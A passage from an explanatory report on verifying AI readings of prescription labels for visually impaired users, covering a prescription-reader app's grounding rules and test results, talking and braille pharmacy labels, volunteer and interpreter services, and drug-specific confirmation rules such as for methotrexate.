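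Most of these nurses were trying to give a patient a medicine despite a torn label or a flat battery, and people at home will have the same motive. If an assistant blocks too many legible labels, users may scan an old box of the same drug to get past the check, or switch to an app without one. A system check still depends partly on people, and its false alarm rate affects how long they put up with it.

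### Checking the answer against the printed words

When there is no usable barcode, software can check whether the words in the model's answer appear in the photograph. A conventional text recogniser reads the label separately, and fixed rules then reject any drug name or dose that the recognised text doesn't support. Engineers call this grounding, and it is meant mainly to catch text the model invented.

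Jayaraman (2026), in *Where Does an On-Device Prescription Reader Lose Medications?*, tested such rules on a phone app that turns photographed prescriptions into suggested reminders. The version in use in October 2026 worked in four steps:

1. A text recogniser, PaddleOCR, read the page and gave a confidence score.
2. A gate rejected the photograph and asked for another if the score was below 0.87.
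3. A very small language model, Gemma 3 with 270 million parameters, picked out the medicines and their doses.
4. A set of rules, which Jayaraman calls the backstop, removed anything the recognised text did not support.

The backstop was designed to omit a medicine rather than invent one. It dropped words known not to be medicines, such as clinic terms, and a made-up drug, "ZolvaX", that the model kept copying from its instructions. It kept a drug name only if the name appeared on a line that looked like a prescription, with a dose or a word such as "tablet". It also replaced the model's frequency and duration with numbers found near the name.

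The test used 49 photographs of 15 made-up prescriptions, six typed and nine handwritten. Several prescriptions appeared in three or more photographs and some listed more than one drug, so there were 76 chances to find a medicine. Jayaraman ran the same saved photographs and recognised text through each version of the app, so differences in lighting or camera angle couldn't affect the comparison. An output counted as unsafe if it named a medicine that wasn't on the prescription.

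| Version | Medicines found (of 76) | Unsafe outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Small model, no gate or backstop | 6 | 45 |
| Small model with only the list of banned words | 6 | 25 |
| Small model with the gate and full backstop | 6 | 1 |
| Rebuilt app with the gate and backstop | 51 | 0 |
| Rebuilt app without the gate | 72 | 0 |

Together, the gate and the backstop cut unsafe outputs from 45 to 1 without losing a correct medicine. The remaining one was "TAB ACEC2OFENAC", a garbled version of a real drug on the page. This is strong evidence that simple rules can catch invented medicines. But the app found only 8% of the medicines (its recall) and none of the handwritten ones. Its output contained only six correct answers, so it was easy for the rules to avoid removing any.

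Once the app could read more, the rules rejected some correct answers. Jayaraman discovered that the software had been cutting out sloping lines of handwriting as upright rectangles, which were mostly blank paper. With that fixed, the model twice named nitrofurantoin correctly, but the backstop rejected it both times because the recogniser had read "Nitrofurantonin". Allowing near matches recovered the drug, but with a larger language model it also let through another garbled name, because a rule loose enough to accept the recogniser's spelling mistakes will also accept some of the model's.

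On 3 November Jayaraman replaced the small model with Qwen2-VL-2B, a two-billion-parameter vision-language model that rereads each prescription line. The new version found all 31 typed medicines and 20 of the 45 handwritten ones, raising recall to 67%. It gave a wrong frequency or duration for three of the 51 medicines it found. It takes about a minute per photograph, up from around 12 seconds, and has to stay on screen throughout.

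### A safeguard that caused errors

Across three test versions, one of the backstop's rules caused 7 of the 8 dosing errors on correctly named medicines. The rule searched for a frequency and duration within 50 characters of the drug's name, which could extend into the next medicine's line. In one case, the model correctly read atorvastatin as once a day, but the rule changed it to twice a day, which was the instruction for metformin. In the replay, the October app made no dosing errors on correctly named medicines, though it found only six medicines.

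The rule corrected ten fields and broke one in one version, but corrected five and broke five in another. Restricting it to the drug's own line cut the rebuilt app's dosing errors from 12 to 3. The original rule could easily cause an error with methotrexate, which doctors often prescribe alongside folic acid. If the two are on neighbouring lines and the folic acid is daily, the rule could change a correct "once a week" for methotrexate to "once a day". Developers should therefore prefer rules that block an answer to rules that rewrite it, because when a block is wrong, the user can at least see that something is missing.

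The gate's score was an average over every character on the page, so one garbled drug line in an otherwise clear page hardly changed it. The gate passed 11 of the 15 photographs in which the software found no prescription line. It also rejected photographs containing 21 of the 25 handwritten medicines that the rebuilt app missed, although the recogniser or the model could read their names. Jayaraman kept the gate as a precaution. For an assistant, scoring the dose line separately would make more sense, since the user will act on that line.

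These results show how the rules behave but not how an app would perform on real prescriptions. One person wrote all the handwriting, took the photographs on one phone and scored the results. That person also chose several of the changes after seeing the errors made on the same photographs. Nobody has tested the rebuilt app on new documents.

The preference for omission also assumes that the user can check the paper prescription. A sighted person who gets one reminder for a prescription with two drugs may notice that the second is missing, but a blind person may not know there is a second drug. Jayaraman recommends that the app state clearly what it didn't read, and for blind users this matters as much as blocking the wrong answer.

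Grounding also can't catch a word that both the recogniser and the model misread, which can easily happen when they share a photograph.

### Labels made to be heard or felt

A pharmacy can spare the patient from photographing the label by providing a way to hear its text read aloud. For a talking label, the pharmacist copies the label's information onto a small radio tag and sticks it to the bottle. A phone or a free reader held close to the tag speaks the text. With ScripTalk, the main US system, the user can hear everything or just the drug's name and dosage, according to AARP's *Talking Labels Aid the Blind with Prescriptions*. The pharmacy chain CVS has a similar system, and Walgreens offers a button-operated device on which a pharmacist records up to 30 seconds of speech.

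With an accessible label from the pharmacy, no model interprets the print, so glare and curvature don't matter. The label can still be wrong if the pharmacy's record is wrong, and the pharmacist can also misspeak when recording a spoken one. The U.S. Access Board's *Prescription Drug Container Labels*, a set of advisory best practices from 2013, recommends putting accessible labels through the same quality control as printed ones. It also recommends that they include the same information in the same order, including any warning stickers, at no extra charge.

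Only some pharmacies offer accessible labels. Some of the pharmacy companies contacted for *Prescription Drug Labels* (2016), a report by the US Congress's auditors, the GAO, said that fewer than 1% of their prescriptions had an accessible label. The Minnesota Department of Health's *Assessment of Audible Prescription Drug Labels* (2025) surveyed pharmacies licensed in the state, and about 40% of the 863 outpatient pharmacies that replied offered audible labels. Of the pharmacies that offered them, all those located in Minnesota belonged to large chains or health systems. About 60% of the pharmacies with audible labels could supply one the same day.

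Pharmacies mostly pay for them. In the survey, costs averaged about $4,000 to start, $2,500 a year and $3 a label. The main supplier told the department to expect around five patients per pharmacy, each with about five refills a year. At those rates, after the first year, a pharmacy would spend $2,575 a year on 25 labels, or $103 each. The supplier's own cost estimates were much lower, but the survey figures help explain why small pharmacies hesitate.

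State laws increasingly require some kind of accessible label. California's *Business and Professions Code section 4076.8* entitles blind and low-vision patients to a free label in a suitable format, including audible, large print or braille. Since July 2025, Colorado has let patients choose between an electronic label, a free reader, and braille or large print, according to Counsel Stack, a legal database. The Minnesota Department of Health's *Accessible Prescription Drug Labels* describes a requirement that took effect in January 2026 and covers large print and braille. Legislators left out audible labels because of doubts about feasibility. Iowa's *Accessible Prescription Labels and Related Materials*, approved in May 2026, requires the state to adopt rules by January 2027 that make pharmacies provide accessible labels or refer patients to a pharmacy that does.

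The braille that EU law requires on medicine boxes gives the name but not the patient's dose, and dispensing stickers can make even the name unreadable. In workshops reported in *Co‐Designing Medication Safety Interventions for Community Pharmacy*, all three groups of visually impaired people and pharmacists said that pharmacies put these stickers over the braille.

There is little evidence on whether any of these labels prevent errors. *Interventions to improve the safe and effective use of medicines*, a systematic review of aids for visually impaired patients, found only seven eligible studies. Minnesota's report raises the question of what errors audible labels might introduce but has no data. The main argument for the labels, and a decent one, is that copying text electronically removes the step where a camera or model could misread it.

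Talking labels also don't help with most medicines already in the cupboard, and pharmacies seldom put them on non-prescription drugs. Minnesota's report mentions Be My Eyes as an app that can read prescription labels, even on round bottles, evidently because pharmacies weren't meeting the need. However, the app's terms exclude relying on its AI to read labels.

### Handing the bottle to a person

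If no other check works, the assistant can offer to connect the user to a sighted person, as Be My Eyes already does. ITPro's *Twilio powers Be My Eyes app to aid the visually impaired* reports that 90% of connections to volunteers took 30 seconds or less, but the app then had 178,000 users and about 17 volunteers for each of them. It now has about ten per user, so the figure may have changed. A Be My Eyes representative told Hadley, an organisation for people with vision loss, that the app matches callers with volunteers in their own time zone and that well over 90% of calls succeed. The failures were usually connection problems, so the success rate doesn't measure how accurately volunteers read. Matching by time zone could also make help slower at night.

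The user loses some privacy, because a stranger sees their name and what they take. Be My Eyes' *Respect, Trust, and Scale* (April 2026) responded to concerns about volunteers posting videos of their calls on social media. The company said this happened in fewer than 20 calls in a million, though if a video showed someone's HIV medicine, the disclosure would be hard to undo.

Aira's interpreters are trained and bonded, and work under confidentiality agreements. They will also photograph a loose pill, enlarge the code on it and look it up. According to AARP, Aira offers up to five free minutes a day, which is enough to read a bottle, and paid plans start at $29 for up to half an hour. AARP's page is undated, so prices may have changed.

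We do not know how often volunteers or interpreters misread medicine labels. The 1% risk assigned to a person in the earlier comparison of refusals was a guess, and a volunteer watching a shaky video could plausibly do worse. A developer could measure this fairly cheaply by having volunteers and the model read the same few hundred photographs and checking their readings against a pharmacist's transcription.

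When the assistant hands over to a human helper, it should pass on the photograph and the question but not its own answer, which could influence how the helper reads the text. A pharmacist is better than a general helper, because they can look up the prescription instead of relying on the printed label, and may notice an instruction that makes no sense for the drug. But pharmacists can be hard to reach. Minnesota's health department reports that nearly half a million people in the state live in areas with poor access to a pharmacy.

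### An old bottle at 2 a.m.

The table compares these options for someone trying to read a worn medicine label in the middle of the night. A second AI app would have to read the same worn print.

| Check | What it can verify | What it misses | Who pays | Old bottle at 2 a.m. |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barcode lookup | Product and strength | The patient's own instructions | Developer | Works on an original pack with an intact code, rarely on a US pharmacy bottle |
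| Grounding in the recognised text | That the answer's words were in the photograph | A word that both readers got wrong | Developer, and the user in waiting time | Works, but a faded label is more likely to fail |
| Talking, braille or large-print label | What the pharmacy wrote, if the label includes the instructions | The pharmacy's mistakes | Mostly the pharmacy | Works only if the pharmacy added one when it dispensed the medicine |
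| Volunteer or paid interpreter | What is legible on the label | Their own misreadings, and many dispensing errors | Volunteers give their time; Aira charges for longer use | Probably available |
| Pharmacist | The prescription itself | Mistakes already in the record, unless they notice | Pharmacy or health system | Only through a late-night pharmacy or out-of-hours line |

Suppose the bottle is the methotrexate and the model misreads "once a week" as "once a day". A barcode would confirm that the drug is methotrexate 2.5 mg but would not catch the error. Grounding would block the answer if the text recogniser read "week" or couldn't make out the word, but not if it also read "day". A talking label would give the right instruction if the pharmacy had entered it correctly.

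The developer can cover much of the remaining gap with one more rule. Once the assistant has identified methotrexate tablets from the barcode or the name, it should refuse to read out a daily schedule until a person has confirmed it. The rule works even when every reader makes the same mistake, because it relies on knowledge of the drug rather than on the photograph. It would also stop the assistant from reading out the wrongly dispensed British label without confirmation. Occasionally, a cancer patient whose doctor did prescribe daily doses for part of a cycle would have to make a needless call.

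Such rules have to be written for each drug, and they catch a dangerous instruction only if it is also abnormal. No rule could detect that a warfarin patient's three tablets should have been two. The assistant would have to rely on the recognised text for that bottle and, if the number was doubtful, on a person.

In the 2 a.m. methotrexate case, the assistant could say that it can't confirm how often to take the tablets, that people with arthritis or psoriasis normally take them once a week, and that the user should wait and ring the pharmacy in the morning. If the user doesn't want to wait, it could offer to call an interpreter or an out-of-hours line. For insulin, it should offer the call first.
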